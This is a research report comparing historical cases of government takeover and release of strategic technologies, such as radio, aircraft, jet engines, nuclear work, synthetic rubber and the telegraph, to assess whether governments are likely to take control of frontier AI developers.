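# What predicts government takeover of strategic technologies, and where AI stands

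## What counts as takeover, and which cases are compared

Some technologies matter so much to national power that governments do not leave them entirely to the market. The French state bought control of most of its aircraft makers in 1936 and 1937. The US Navy ran the country's private radio stations through the First World War and then gave them up. By contrast, the US government paid for a good part of early computing but never tried to own a computer maker.

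*The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020), by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, describes three ways an asset can be strategic. It may support a valuable industry that only a few firms in the world can enter, it may benefit the rest of the economy or the armed forces, or its supply may depend on foreigners who could cut it off. Oil meets all three criteria.

Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models of the day and the firms that train them, has drawn new attention to this history. Private companies build these models, and forecasts that governments will step in rely heavily on precedent. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that strategic technologies reach government control by different paths but that the story "arrives at the same destination". *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes private AI development as a departure from nuclear weapons,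 space exploration and telecommunications, and expects that the US government may seek more control. In *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney asked eleven forecasters and policy experts for predictions about AI, then showed them data on past American innovations and let them revise their answers. The usefulness of such precedents depends on which features of past technologies were associated with takeover and whether AI shares them.

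### Takeover, release and the steps between

Takeover here means that the state acquires majority ownership or exclusive operation of a technology or firm that was in private hands. The term includes takeovers that are temporary or that the state pays for. Release means that the state transfers a technology it owns or operates to private owners or operators.

Much of what people call government control is not ownership. *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, for instance, predicts government control over strategic applications and explicitly distinguishes this from ownership. This report uses a five-step scale to separate such claims.

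- **0, ordinary law.** After the federal government gave up Samuel Morse's telegraph line in the 1840s, American telegraph companies answered to much the same law as other businesses.
- **1, purchasing, export and secrecy rules.** American makers of strong encryption needed export licences for their products through most of the 1990s. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) treats cryptography, satellites and Cold War export controls as precedents for AI.
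- **2, compelled supply or directed production.** Title I of the Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other work.
- **3, minority stake or government seat.** The Radio Corporation of America, founded in 1919, admitted a US Navy admiral to its board meetings to put the government's views.
- **4, majority ownership or exclusive operation.** France took two-thirds of the shares in its new aircraft companies.

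The scale ranks legal forms, not how often the state gets what it wants, so a strict export regime at step 1 may well constrain a firm more than a passive state shareholder at step 3. Step 4 also covers quite different arrangements. Under a French law of 1936, the War Ministry ran nine munitions firms as state arsenals, while the Air Ministry kept private investors and several of the old owners.

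### The decision to take and the decision to let go

A government can take over a technology only if it is in private hands. If the state built the technology and still owns it, the government faces a separate decision, whether to keep it or release it. The Manhattan Project, the wartime American programme that built the atomic bomb, is a poor precedent for takeover because no American company had an atomic bomb business for the government to take over, though it is often cited as a precedent for a state AI project.

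Pooling the two decisions produces a misleading pattern. Suppose a researcher lists important technologies, marks the ones a government controlled, and finds that state-built military technologies are usually marked. Much of that result arises because the government had those technologies from the start. It is almost no evidence of whether a government would take a similar technology from a firm that had built it with its own money.

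The forecast by Anderson-Samways and Delaney shows why a government-led project should be distinguished from a takeover. They count a project as government-led if the government decides when development starts and stops and also acquires the result. That is a sensible test of who builds a technology, but a state laboratory can pass it without the government taking over a private firm. Assuming that an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold appears in the US by 2035, their participants gave a 34 percent chance that a government-led project would build the first one. Only 4 points of that went to a government nationalizing a single company midway through development, against 14 for a government-led consortium and 9 for a single private contractor, so quoting the 34 percent as the chance of nationalization greatly overstates it. The 4 percent is probably a slight underestimate of takeover,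 because a consortium could include a nationalized laboratory.

Governments face both decisions in turn for some technologies. The Navy ran American radio from 1917 until it returned to private hands in 1920, so radio counts as two cases.

### Six variables

The comparison uses six features that might plausibly push a government toward takeover or away from it.

| Variable | Meaning | Reading |
|---|---|---|
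| Origin | Whether the state or private parties paid for and ran the work that first made the technology function | State or private; mixed if one paid and the other ran the work |
| Military importance at birth | How far the first working version served, or sold to, armed forces or intelligence services | High if they commissioned it or were its main first buyers |
| Emergence in war | Whether the technology first reached useful scale while the deciding country was at war | Yes or no |
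| Capital intensity | The investment needed to build the technology at useful scale, as a share of the economy of its time | High above 0.1 percent of GDP |
| Need for secrecy | How much harm the government believes would follow if the knowledge or product spread | High if it classified the work or tried to stop publication or export |
| Civilian market | Sales to buyers other than the military and intelligence services at the time of the decision | High if those buyers took more than half |

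The cut-offs are crude. The 0.1 percent threshold comes from Anderson-Samways and Delaney, who use it to identify megaprojects, and equals around $30 billion in the American economy of 2026. The majority rule for the civilian market is even simpler, and doesn't distinguish an industry with a few civilian customers from one with almost none.

A technology's origin, its military importance at birth and whether it emerged in war stay fixed. Capital intensity, secrecy and the civilian market change, sometimes quickly, so they have to be scored as of the date of the decision. In 1946, for example, the US government found too few buyers for its main synthetic rubber plants to sell them as a group. By 1955 commercial demand had grown enough that the officials in charge of the sale were confident it would keep the plants running. The 1955 market alone would not explain why the government had kept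 the plants for so long.

Secrecy raises a related difficulty because the variable depends on what officials believed. American officials feared that the spread of strong encryption would stop them from eavesdropping, so encryption scores high whether or not that fear came true.

A technology's score can also depend on the date chosen for its origin. The aeroplane's origin is clearly private if it is dated from the Wright brothers' first flight in 1903, but armies bought the first aircraft made in the thousands. The table dates each technology from its first working version. This rule is consistent, though it gives more weight to inventors than to the people who later made the technology useful.

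### The cases

The last column gives the step on the control scale once the decision had taken effect.

| Decision | Case | Country | Dates | Owner at the start | Outcome | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take | Radio | US | 1917 | Private companies | Takeover for the war | 4 |
| Take | Aircraft | US | 1917 | Private companies | Left private, with a patent pool and directed production | 2 |
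| Take | Junkers, aircraft maker | Germany | 1933 | Hugo Junkers | Takeover | 4 |
| Take | Aircraft | France | 1936–37 | Private companies | Takeover | 4 |
| Take | Nuclear work | UK | 1941 | Universities and the chemical firm ICI, with state money | Takeover | 4 |
| Take | Power Jets, jet-engine developer | UK | 1944 | Private shareholders, with state money | Takeover | 4 |
| Take | Computers and integrated circuits | US | 1945–1960s | Universities and private companies | Left private | 1 |
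| Take | Crypto AG, cipher-machine maker | Switzerland | 1970 | Private owner | Secret takeover by US and West German intelligence | 4 |
| Take | Rolls-Royce, aero-engine maker | UK | 1971 | Private shareholders | Takeover | 4 |
| Take | Recombinant DNA | US | 1973–80 | Universities, then start-ups | Left private | 0 |
| Take | Public-key cryptography, encryption without a shared secret key | US | 1976–2000 | University researchers, then companies | Left private, with export controls | 1 |
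| Let go | Morse's telegraph | US | 1844–47 | Federal government | Release | 0 |
| Let go | Radio | US | 1919–20 | Navy | Release | 3 |
| Let go | Atomic energy | US | 1946–54 | Federal government | Partial release: private power reactors, state weapons | 1 and 4 |
| Let go | Synthetic rubber | US | 1946–55 | Federal government | Release | 1 |
| Let go | Space launch | US | 1984–86 | NASA and the Air Force | Release | 1 |
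| Let go | ARPANET and NSFNET, forerunners of the internet | US | 1990–95 | Federal agencies | Release | 0 |
| Let go | Landsat, Earth-imaging satellites | US | 1984–92 | Federal government | Release, later reversed | 4 |
| Let go | GPS, satellite navigation | US | 1983–2000 | Air Force | Kept, with a free public signal | 4 |

Some rows fit badly. British nuclear research already ran largely on public money when ICI offered to take charge of it in 1941, so describing it as in "private hands" stretches the phrase. Power Jets has the same problem to a lesser degree.

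When the French left won an election on a promise to nationalize war industries, Germany was rearming and French aircraft makers had resisted years of official pressure to merge and modernize. *State Capitalism and Working-Class Radicalism in the French Aircraft Industry* (Chapman 1990) describes the alternatives open to the air minister, Pierre Cot. He could follow Britain in bringing car firms into aircraft production, or use a 1935 decree that let the state force mergers through defence contracts. Cot thought his budget was too small to move firms with incentives, but the nationalization law gave him 270 million francs to buy them. He took two-thirds of the shares instead of all of them, so the money covered about 80 percent of the airframe sector. He grouped the factories into five regional companies (Dassault Aviation counts six) and kept leading manufacturers to run them. The German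 threat alone doesn't explain this takeover, because the Naval Ministry faced the same threat under the same law, yet took only two minor firms and left shipbuilding private.

Synthetic rubber was a private invention, but the US government owned the wartime industry built on it. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959) traces the main tyre rubber to research by the German chemical cartel I.G. Farben, whose American patent rights passed to Standard Oil of New Jersey. The government built the plants and hired companies to operate them. In the early 1950s, TIME reported, its 28 plants still supplied nearly all of the country's synthetic rubber. They had originally cost about $550 million, roughly a quarter of one percent of American GDP in 1943, which is well above the threshold for high capital intensity.

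The US Congress declared in the Rubber Act of 1948 that a free, competitive industry would serve national security best. The government did not finish selling its plants until 1955, partly because the Korean War interrupted a plan that President Truman had endorsed in 1950. The sale contracts required buyers to restore equivalent capacity within 180 days if the government asked. Solo considered this clause weak because it excused buyers who could not get labour or materials, and both were likely to be short in the kind of emergency it was meant for. Most plants went to the companies already operating them. Canada found no private buyer for its plant and turned it into a state company, which found export markets and paid dividends to the Treasury.

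Government and private money both funded the development of computers. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an electronic computer that a team at the University of Pennsylvania finished in 1945. Its chief designers then left to start a computer company. Texas Instruments and Fairchild largely used their own money to develop the first integrated circuits, which put a whole circuit on one chip. Missile and space programmes bought much of the early output. Anderson-Samways and Delaney name both the computer and the atomic bomb as historical analogues for AI. Unlike the bomb, the computer was developed without a government takeover, since the government was an enormous customer of the firms but did not take control of them.

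Recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genetic material from different organisms, was developed in university laboratories in California in 1973, and public grants funded much of the work. In 1976, the National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines that bound the researchers it funded but had no legal force over purely private work. Leung (2019), in *Who will govern artificial intelligence?*, dates the start of American biotechnology's commercial phase to 1980.

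In space launch, private contractors built American rockets while federal agencies controlled the business of launching them. The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 set up licensing for private launches, and in 1986, after the loss of the shuttle Challenger, the Reagan administration took most commercial satellites off the shuttle. Leung dates the start of American aerospace's commercial phase to 1992, so the government was giving up control of the launch business before most of the expected civilian customers existed.

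### How the choice of cases may mislead

A technology qualifies if officials at the time thought it mattered to national security and a government had a real choice about who would own or run it. Leung uses a narrower filter, general purpose technologies with both vast economic value and security importance, and studies aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. That filter would exclude synthetic rubber and probably Crypto AG. The wider filter used here still excludes the nationalization of railways, mines and banks, which many French Socialists also wanted in 1936, for reasons that had more to do with controlling investment than with weapons.

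Seven of the eleven decisions about whether to take over a technology ended in takeover. This share is not a base rate (the share of comparable past cases in which an outcome occurred), because seizures leave behind statutes and compensation claims, while technologies that no minister considered taking leave historians little to find. The transistor and the laser could both be added to the technologies left private, and enough such additions would lower the share considerably. Comparisons between cases are more reliable than the share, but missing cases can distort them too. If many of the missing technologies also had high military importance, then military importance predicts takeover less well than the table suggests.

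Aviation supplies five of the eleven decisions to take and four of the seven takeovers, so a pattern specific to that industry could be mistaken for a general rule. Thirteen of the nineteen cases are American, including every decision to let go. If the US government has an unusual preference for private enterprise, its effects would look in this sample like effects of the technology. Canada's rubber plant is slight evidence of this problem. The Soviet Union and Maoist China are absent because their governments had already abolished most of the private ownership that a takeover requires.

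## State or private origin, and military importance at birth

Governments mostly build technologies that their armed forces want, so origin and military importance are hard to separate. Six of the eight decisions to let go concern technologies that a government built or paid for, and four of those six (atomic energy, space launch, GPS and ARPANET) began as military work. When a government keeps control of a military technology that it built or paid for, either variable could be the reason. Civilian technologies built by a state and military technologies built by private parties help separate the two variables.

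| | High military importance at birth | Low military importance at birth |
|---|---|---|
| **State built or paid for it** | Atomic bomb (US): kept. GPS: kept. ARPANET: released | Landsat: released, later taken back. Morse's Washington–Baltimore telegraph line: released |
| **Private parties built it** | Power Jets: taken. Integrated circuits: left private | Telephone (US): taken in 1918, returned in 1919. Recombinant DNA: left private |

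Two entries have mixed origins. Samuel Morse had a working telegraph before Congress paid for a line, and public grants supported much of the research on recombinant DNA. The table shows which combinations are possible, but not how common they are. Among privately developed technologies, both those with military importance at birth and those without it include some that governments took over and some that stayed private, so neither origin nor early military importance alone determines the outcome.

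### How each variable could lead to state ownership

A government that owns a technology keeps it by default. The agency in charge already has staff, premises and a budget, while anyone who wants a sale must find a buyer, agree on a price and often get a law passed. To take a technology from private owners, a government needs legal power, money and an official willing to use them. The French Air Ministry had all three in 1936, but the Naval Ministry was unwilling to use its powers under the same law.

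By default, a government keeps a technology it already owns, but only while keeping it requires no new money. It can hold a patent for years without a vote, but a service that runs at a loss needs more funding, and if the legislature does nothing, the service will close or pass into private hands.

Military importance gives governments other reasons to take over a technology. If the armed forces are the only buyer, the state already covers the firm's costs, and private ownership can look like a way of paying shareholders for risks that taxpayers bore. Commanders also want to control how the technology is used, which designs factories make first, and who receives them. Officials who want to deny the technology to enemies may prefer to keep the work with government employees on government premises, because a private company could license it abroad.

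Governments have cheaper ways to get most of this, though. A dominant buyer can set terms by contract, as American missile and space programmes could with the makers of early integrated circuits. Governments can also set priorities through production orders and bind private firms with secrecy laws. Military importance is therefore a good reason to expect some government control, but a much weaker reason to expect ownership. On this view, takeover should happen mainly where contracts, orders and secrecy rules have failed, or where taking over the firm costs very little.

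### ICI's offer and Tube Alloys

British work on the atomic bomb started in universities, and its military importance was as high as it could be from the start. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at Birmingham, argued that a small sphere of uranium-235 could explode with the force of thousands of tons of TNT. Henry Tizard, who chaired the government's scientific committee on air defence, set up the MAUD Committee to follow this up. Its 1941 report, reproduced in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *MAUD Committee Report*, describes research on uranium "for military purposes" going back to 1939.

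Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), Britain's leading chemical firm, was also interested in nuclear energy. In 1941 the physicist Hans Halban worked with the company on ways to use it, and a committee under MAUD coordinated ICI's research with that of the universities, according to the Wellcome Collection's archive record *MAUD Committee*. ICI itself then offered to develop nuclear energy.

The government ran the programme itself instead of leaving it to ICI. It created the Directorate of Tube Alloys, a deliberately dull cover name, inside the Department of Scientific and Industrial Research. According to *The British Mission*, an outline of Britain's part in the bomb project, Wallace Akers, recruited from ICI, led the technical side, and Sir John Anderson, a senior minister, guided policy. The directorate paid universities and companies to do the research. NDA Archives, which holds records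 of the British nuclear industry, singles out ICI among them, and the company kept a good deal of the work.

The British government had no shares to buy or plant to seize. Most of the scientists worked in universities on public money, so keeping control required little more than refusing an offer. The case is therefore quite weak evidence of what Britain would have done if ICI had already built a nuclear business with its own capital.

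Military importance explains the refusal better than origin does, though it fits nuclear power less well because nuclear power had obvious civilian uses. Civilian and military uses were hard to separate, since a reactor can also make plutonium, another bomb material. The law came later. *No Private Ownership in Britain*, an April 1946 news report preserved by Papers Past, announced a bill to put all atomic energy development under public control and ownership. By then the field had no private owners to remove, so the government was closing it to future ones.

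### Power Jets

Frank Whittle was a Royal Air Force officer who realised in 1929 that a gas turbine could drive an aircraft with a jet of exhaust instead of a propeller. In January 1936 he and two former RAF pilots, Rolf Dudley Williams and J. C. B. Tinling, founded Power Jets with backing from an investment bank. The bank initially invested £2,000 and had an option to invest another £18,000, most of which it never invested. Whittle's engine first ran on 12 April 1937. The Air Ministry did not sign its first contract with the firm, for £5,000, until March 1938, according to the timeline *Power Jets a brief resumé*.

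The jet engine looks private if origin depends on who paid for the first working version. But Nahum (2002), in *World War to Cold War*, a history of the British aircraft industry, argues that Whittle's company was "almost a surrogate official project" from the start, and disputes the usual picture of a lone inventor fighting official indifference. The Air Ministry had sent Whittle to Cambridge, paid his salary and let him work on the engine more or less full time. The head of the Air Council was also a party to the agreement that created the firm. "Mixed" is therefore probably the fairest score for the engine's origin.

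Military importance made Power Jets more dependent on the state. By June 1938 the firm had £1,200 left, and the Official Secrets Act made it hard to approach private investors. In 1939 the ministry bought the engine and lent it back. Public funding followed, which Nahum puts at £12,000 in 1939, £191,000 in 1941 and £523,000 in 1942. By the end of 1943 it totalled about £1.3 million, more than sixty times the private investment.

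Officials were by then tired of the arrangement. They had assigned the car maker Rover to manufacture Whittle's engine, and Rover and Power Jets quarrelled constantly over who controlled the design. In December 1942 Sir Wilfrid Freeman, chief executive of the Ministry of Aircraft Production, proposed that Rolls-Royce take over Power Jets, but he didn't force the matter. Nahum suggests one likely reason: the ministry had no administrative or financial means of making one private company absorb another. Rolls-Royce took over Rover's jet factory instead. Private ownership had therefore protected Power Jets for a time, even though the state was paying nearly all its bills.

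Sir Stafford Cripps, the Minister of Aircraft Production, took over Power Jets. He wanted permanent research institutions for the aircraft industry after the war, and in April 1944 he told the House of Commons that the national interest required a government-owned centre for gas turbine research (Hansard, 1944). Wartime shortages of labour and materials made it hard to build a new centre, and Power Jets already had a nearly new factory at Whetstone. According to Nahum, the takeover went through because it served Cripps's larger plans and let officials get rid of a difficult contractor.

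The two sides could not agree on the value of the company's assets. On 1 December 1943 Cripps told the directors that the Treasury would pay no more than £100,000, and the ministry refused arbitration. If they refused to sell, Cripps could take back the Whetstone factory and its machinery, which the state owned, use wartime powers to direct the staff into a new government company, and leave Power Jets with its patents and little else. The directors warned shareholders that holding out might lose them most of their money.

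The final price was about £135,500. Williams and Tinling received roughly £46,800 each, and those who had invested cash or services shared the remaining £42,000 or so. Whittle had given up his financial interest and received nothing from the sale, though a royal commission on awards to inventors later granted him £100,000. One shareholder's lawyers objected that the directors had sold just when Whittle's work had made the company enormously valuable. The objection had merit, because the price reflected what the owners would have kept if they had refused to sell, and it is a poor guide to what the jet engine was worth. It was about a tenth of the public money already spent on the firm.

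Military importance contributed less to the nationalization of Power Jets than the timing suggests. The state did not need to own the company to use its inventions. According to Hansard, Cripps had told Parliament that Whittle's right to dispose of the invention was subject to free use by the Crown if required. Rolls-Royce and de Havilland were also developing jet engines, with at least as much military value, and both stayed private. Whittle had urged Cripps in April 1943 to nationalize the whole gas turbine industry, but Cripps nationalized only Power Jets. When a member of Parliament asked whether the same policy would apply to inventions owned by bigger companies, Cripps replied, according to Hansard, "This is not a policy; it is a specific case".

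Cripps said in another answer in Hansard that the government had largely supplied the facilities of the private firms developing jet engines, so public money does not clearly distinguish the firms either. They differed more clearly in bargaining power. Rolls-Royce had other products, a record of getting engines into production and a strong dislike of outside direction. Power Jets had one customer, which owned its factory and had lost confidence in its management. Britain took over the suppliers that were weak or troublesome and left the most capable ones alone. The wartime takeover of Short Brothers, an aircraft maker with poor production and management, fits this pattern.

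The new state company, Power Jets (Research and Development), absorbed the turbine staff of the government's main aircraft laboratory in April 1944. Whittle wanted the company to develop complete engines and give the designs to manufacturers, but the manufacturers resisted. In July 1946 the government turned the company into a conventional research establishment, so production stayed in private hands even after this takeover.

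### Morse's telegraph

Congress paid for the first American telegraph line as a civilian experiment. In 1842 Morse strung wires between a House committee room and a Senate one to show that his device worked. WETA's *What Hath God Wrought* (2024) reports that members of the House then mocked the idea, and one proposed a line to the moon. The House approved $30,000 by six votes. Edward L. Morse's *The District of Columbia's Part in the Early History of the Telegraph* (1900) reports that the bill passed on 3 March 1843, the last day of the session, though 140 others were ahead of it that morning. The line from Washington to Baltimore opened in May 1844.

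The Post Office took charge of the telegraph line and opened it to paying customers on 1 April 1845. In six months the line cost more than $3,000 to run and earned a few hundred dollars. Late that year, Morse offered to sell the telegraph to the government for $100,000. According to the US Postal Service's short history *Telegraph* (2008), Postmaster General Cave Johnson refused because he doubted that any rate of postage would cover the costs. The US Senate's history page *May 24, 1844* reports that Congress also declined to extend the line or buy Morse's patents.

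In his report for 1845, Johnson praised the telegraph as a means of spreading news and warned that private owners might use it for speculation, according to USPS's *Cave Johnson*. USPS's *What hath God wrought?* notes that he urged the government to keep control while admitting that the service would never pay for itself. Congress stopped funding the telegraph anyway. One Postal Service history then describes a sale on 4 March 1847, while another describes a lease to private operators.

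The government had to decide both whether to keep the telegraph line it owned and whether to acquire Morse's patents, which a national state telegraph would have required. It had a willing administrator but no money for either. The line needed a new appropriation to survive, so state ownership was not the default. The armed forces did not depend on the line, so no powerful department had a reason to fund it. Private investors saw a business opportunity, and by June 1846 telegraph lines joined Washington, Baltimore, Philadelphia, New York, Boston and Buffalo.

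Neither origin nor military importance at birth can explain later changes in who controlled the telegraph, because both were fixed from the start. The government gave up the telegraph in 1847. President Wilson put the telegraph and telephone networks under the Postmaster General in 1918, during the First World War, and Congress returned them to private owners in July 1919, against the Postmaster General's wishes.

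### Is a militarily useful technology a strategic one?

Ding and Dafoe argue in *The Logic of Strategic Assets* that military usefulness is not enough to make an asset strategic. They propose a formula:

**Strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry between nations**

Importance is the asset's economic or military usefulness. An externality is a benefit or harm that a firm or military service does not consider when making a decision, so it invests too little or accepts too much risk. Rivalry is how much the effects help one nation relative to its competitors. Ding and Dafoe call rivalry "nationalization", but they do not mean state ownership.

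Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores near zero on any of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to infantry platoons, but most countries can easily make or buy it, so it needs no special attention from national leaders. ITER, the international fusion reactor project, is important and far too expensive for ordinary firms, but it is not strategic because 35 countries share the results and no single country gains much of an advantage.

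The three ways in which an asset can be strategic are three sources of externality. Ding and Dafoe call them strategic logics and give each a name:

- **Cumulative (high entry barriers).** The main example is aircraft engines since 1945: Chinese makers still lagged behind the leaders despite state support when Ding and Dafoe wrote.
- **Infrastructure (widely shared benefits).** The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but did not share it with the air force, while Britain built radar into a single air defence system.
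- **Dependency (foreign supply).** Before the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and the British blockade stopped the shipments.

The theory identifies when an asset deserves leaders' attention. It does not predict who will own the asset, and a government can correct an externality with subsidies or contracts without owning it. Still, if the formula captures what makes governments care about a technology, its scores should bear some relation to what governments did. The scores below are rough judgements, except the one for aircraft engines, which Ding and Dafoe rate as strategic from 1945.

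| Case | Importance | Externality | Rivalry | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British nuclear work, 1941 | Very high | High | Very high | Kept control |
| British jet engines, 1944 | High | High, especially in research | High | Took one research firm, left manufacturers private |
| Morse's telegraph, 1845–47 | High for the economy, low for the military | High | Uncertain | Let it go |

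Nuclear work fits the theory well if it is scored as of 1941. ICI could not have been expected to weigh every consequence of a bomb for the war, so the externality was large. Once a state runs the whole programme, it bears those consequences itself, and Ding and Dafoe accept that nuclear weapons may then score low on externality. A researcher who scored the technology after the government took charge could therefore wrongly conclude that the state had taken something with little strategic value.

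For jet engines, the formula helps to explain what the government wanted. Cripps argued for a research centre whose results would go to every engine maker, and a private firm has little reason to pay for research that helps its competitors. This infrastructure logic explains the choice of research over production better than military importance does, since production mattered just as much to the RAF. But it does not explain why the centre had to be Power Jets. The state-owned factory and the quarrels with the ministry are needed to explain that.

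The telegraph is hard to classify. Johnson claimed that it was worth more to the country than it earned, which is an argument about externalities, and a network of wires mostly benefits the country that has it. On that reading, Congress overlooked a strategic asset. But the invention spread to nearly every country within a few years, which lowers its score for rivalry. Private firms also built the American network quickly without federal ownership, so whatever market failure Johnson had in mind was evidently not severe enough to stop them.

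Military importance alone would have sorted these three cases about as well as the formula. The formula is better at explaining why governments give little attention to some weapons and a lot to some civilian technologies, but it predicts ownership poorly. Ding and Dafoe rate integrated circuits and recombinant DNA as strategic from 1980, yet the US government left both industries private. A high score seems to predict government involvement, which could be anything from research grants to a state monopoly.

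### What origin can predict

A technology's origin helps predict which decision a government will face. But origin varies little or not at all among technologies in private hands, so it cannot explain why Britain took over Power Jets while the United States left the makers of integrated circuits alone.

Measuring origin by the state's share of early funding shows some variation between cases, but doesn't help much in predicting takeover. Public money paid for most of the British nuclear research and most of Power Jets' work, and the state ended up owning both. Public money also supported early American computing and recombinant DNA research, yet the government took over neither industry.

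State ownership of the plant may matter more than state funding of the research. Cripps could threaten to take back Power Jets' Whetstone factory because the state had built it, and that threat kept the takeover price down. But he left other jet-engine firms private even though the government had supplied much of their equipment. The takeover of Power Jets also depended on the company's weakness and the minister's determination.

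## War and rearmament

The directors of Power Jets might well have held out for a better price if Stafford Cripps had not had wartime powers to back up his threats. But governments at war leave most of their suppliers in private hands, so war alone isn't enough to cause a takeover.

War could make takeover more likely in three ways:

- **Urgent demand.** The armed forces suddenly need much more of something, or need to decide who may use it, and officials lose patience with negotiation.
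- **Emergency legal powers.** Many laws allow a government to take property only during a war or national emergency.
- **Weaker political resistance.** Legislators and owners who would fight a takeover in peacetime are reluctant to obstruct a war effort.

All these pressures weaken when the fighting stops. If they are the main causes of wartime takeover, we would expect governments to give back most of what they take after the war, and a takeover that lasts needs further explanation.

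These pressures also depend on whether the country is at war when it makes the decision, not on whether the technology emerged in war. American companies were running radio stations years before 1917, but the Navy still took over radio in wartime.

### American seizure powers

Congress authorized presidents to seize industrial property at least 16 times between 1916 and 1952, by Justice Felix Frankfurter's count in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Frankfurter listed the laws in an appendix, which Justia reproduces. The main ones for manufacturing and communications were:

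| Year | Law | What the president could take | Main condition | End of the power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1916 | National Defense Act, section 120 | Plants able to make army supplies | War or imminent war, and an owner who refused government orders | No date set |
| 1917 | Naval Emergency Fund Act | Factories, with or without the owner's agreement | War | No date set |
| 1918 | Joint resolution on communications | Telegraph, telephone, cable and radio systems | National security or defence | July 1919 |
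| 1940 | Selective Training and Service Act, section 9 | Plants able to make war supplies | An owner who refused government orders | March 1947 |
| 1943 | War Labor Disputes Act | Plants and mines useful to the war | A labour dispute that threatened the war effort | December 1946 |
| 1950 | Defense Production Act, Title II | Equipment, supplies and facilities | Urgent defence need and no other source | June 1953 |

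Frankfurter concluded that Congress regarded seizure as a drastic power and limited it in every law that granted it. Several of the laws applied only to owners who had refused an order. The 1943 act required the government to return a plant within 60 days after restoring its productive efficiency.

Presidents could still stretch these powers. In April 1944 Franklin Roosevelt ordered the seizure of the mail-order retailer Montgomery Ward's Chicago facilities, on grounds that would have covered almost any large company at the time. According to Lawfare, Attorney General Francis Biddle justified the seizure by stressing the company's importance to the wartime economy, including a division that made parts for military aircraft.

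Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, soon after the Korean War began. It modelled the act on the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942 (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). In 1951, Congress limited the act's requisition power mainly to movable property, after which the government had to go through a court to take land or buildings.

### The steel seizure of 1952

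In April 1952 the steelworkers' union gave notice of a national strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger American troops in Korea, and a few hours before the deadline he ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills. Company presidents stayed on as managers for the government, and the firms could keep paying dividends. The seizure was formally step 4 on the control scale, because the state claimed exclusive operation, but in practice it was closer to step 2, directed production.

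The government argued that Truman had inherent power to avert a catastrophe. He did not rely on the Defense Production Act, and the government called one of the act's seizure procedures "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming." On 2 June the Supreme Court rejected the claim of inherent power by six votes to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the power had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither supplied it.

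In a separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. He put the steel seizure in the weakest category because Congress had already laid down other procedures for taking property. In 1947, Congress had also considered a general power to seize strike-bound plants, and the House had voted it down by more than three to one. Justice William O. Douglas added that the government owes compensation even for a temporary seizure, and that only Congress can raise the money to pay it.

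The ruling doesn't protect companies from a takeover that Congress wants, since Black wrote that Congress could authorize the taking of private property for public use. Frankfurter also left open whether a president could order a brief seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. The government had not relied on powers that come from a declared war. Although the Korean War had created urgent demand for steel, the ruling made a fast takeover depend on a law that Congress had already passed.

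Congress let the requisition title of the Defense Production Act lapse on 30 June 1953. The act, which US officials threatened to use against an AI company in 2026, still gives the president priority over a firm's output but not the power to requisition its property.

### Radio in the First World War

The US Navy sought a radio monopoly before the United States entered World War I. In December 1916, Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels asked Congress to buy every commercial station within two years and to license no new ones (Howeth 1963, *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly*). Daniels complained of interference between stations, duplicated effort and poor radio discipline, and wanted the government to control the stations before any sign of hostilities. American Marconi, the dominant company, led opposition to the resulting bill, joined by radio engineers and most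 of the amateur associations. Congress had not acted on the bill when the United States entered the war.

On 6 April 1917 President Wilson ordered the government to operate or close private radio stations as the war required. The U.S. State Department's *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) shows that Wilson relied on existing legal power under the Radio Act of 1912. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, the Navy had 55 stations of its own at the start of 1917 and took over 59 commercial ones under the order.

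The Navy censored private radio stations even while the US was neutral. American Marconi challenged one such action in court, lost, and reopened its station in January 1915 under the Navy's rules, according to United States Early Radio History. Once the US entered the war, the Navy also urgently needed long-distance capacity, much of which private companies owned. Navy Radio's *Engineering Bureau WWI* lists high-power stations that the Navy seized from Marconi, from the American company Federal Telegraph, and from German and other foreign owners.

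The Navy operated radio stations during the war without owning them, so Daniels began buying them. The Navy acquired Federal Telegraph's patents and stations, then American Marconi's coastal stations. It also persuaded the US Shipping Board to buy the radio equipment on American seagoing ships. Howeth reports that officials cited wartime necessity, but they also wanted to keep British influence out of American radio after the war. American Marconi was a subsidiary of British Marconi and could not prove that Americans held most of its shares.

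After the Armistice, Daniels asked Congress to make the Navy's control permanent. Congressman Edmonds of Pennsylvania rebuked him for taking over the commercial systems "without the consent of Congress", and on 16 January 1919 the House committee unanimously shelved the bill. Howeth attributes much of this to the Republican victory in the 1918 elections. The election is at most part of the explanation, because the newly elected members had not yet taken their seats, and the bill's sponsor, Joshua Alexander, chaired the committee that shelved it.

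Most Navy officials then switched to supporting a strong private company under American control, and the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), founded that October, became that company. Wilson had already approved returning the stations to their owners, and the return took effect on 1 March 1920.

This sequence is unusually good evidence that war matters. The same department asked Congress for much the same monopoly before and after the war and failed both times, and it gained control of the stations only during the war. But the declaration of war brought emergency powers into force, increased demand and made opposition harder all at once, so the case can't show which mattered most.

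### Aircraft in the same war

American aircraft makers dealt with the same government during the same war, and their products had at least as much military use as radio. The armed forces wanted far more aircraft than the industry had ever made and also worried about patents, since Wright-Martin, which held the Wright brothers' patent, was asking other makers for a 5 percent royalty.

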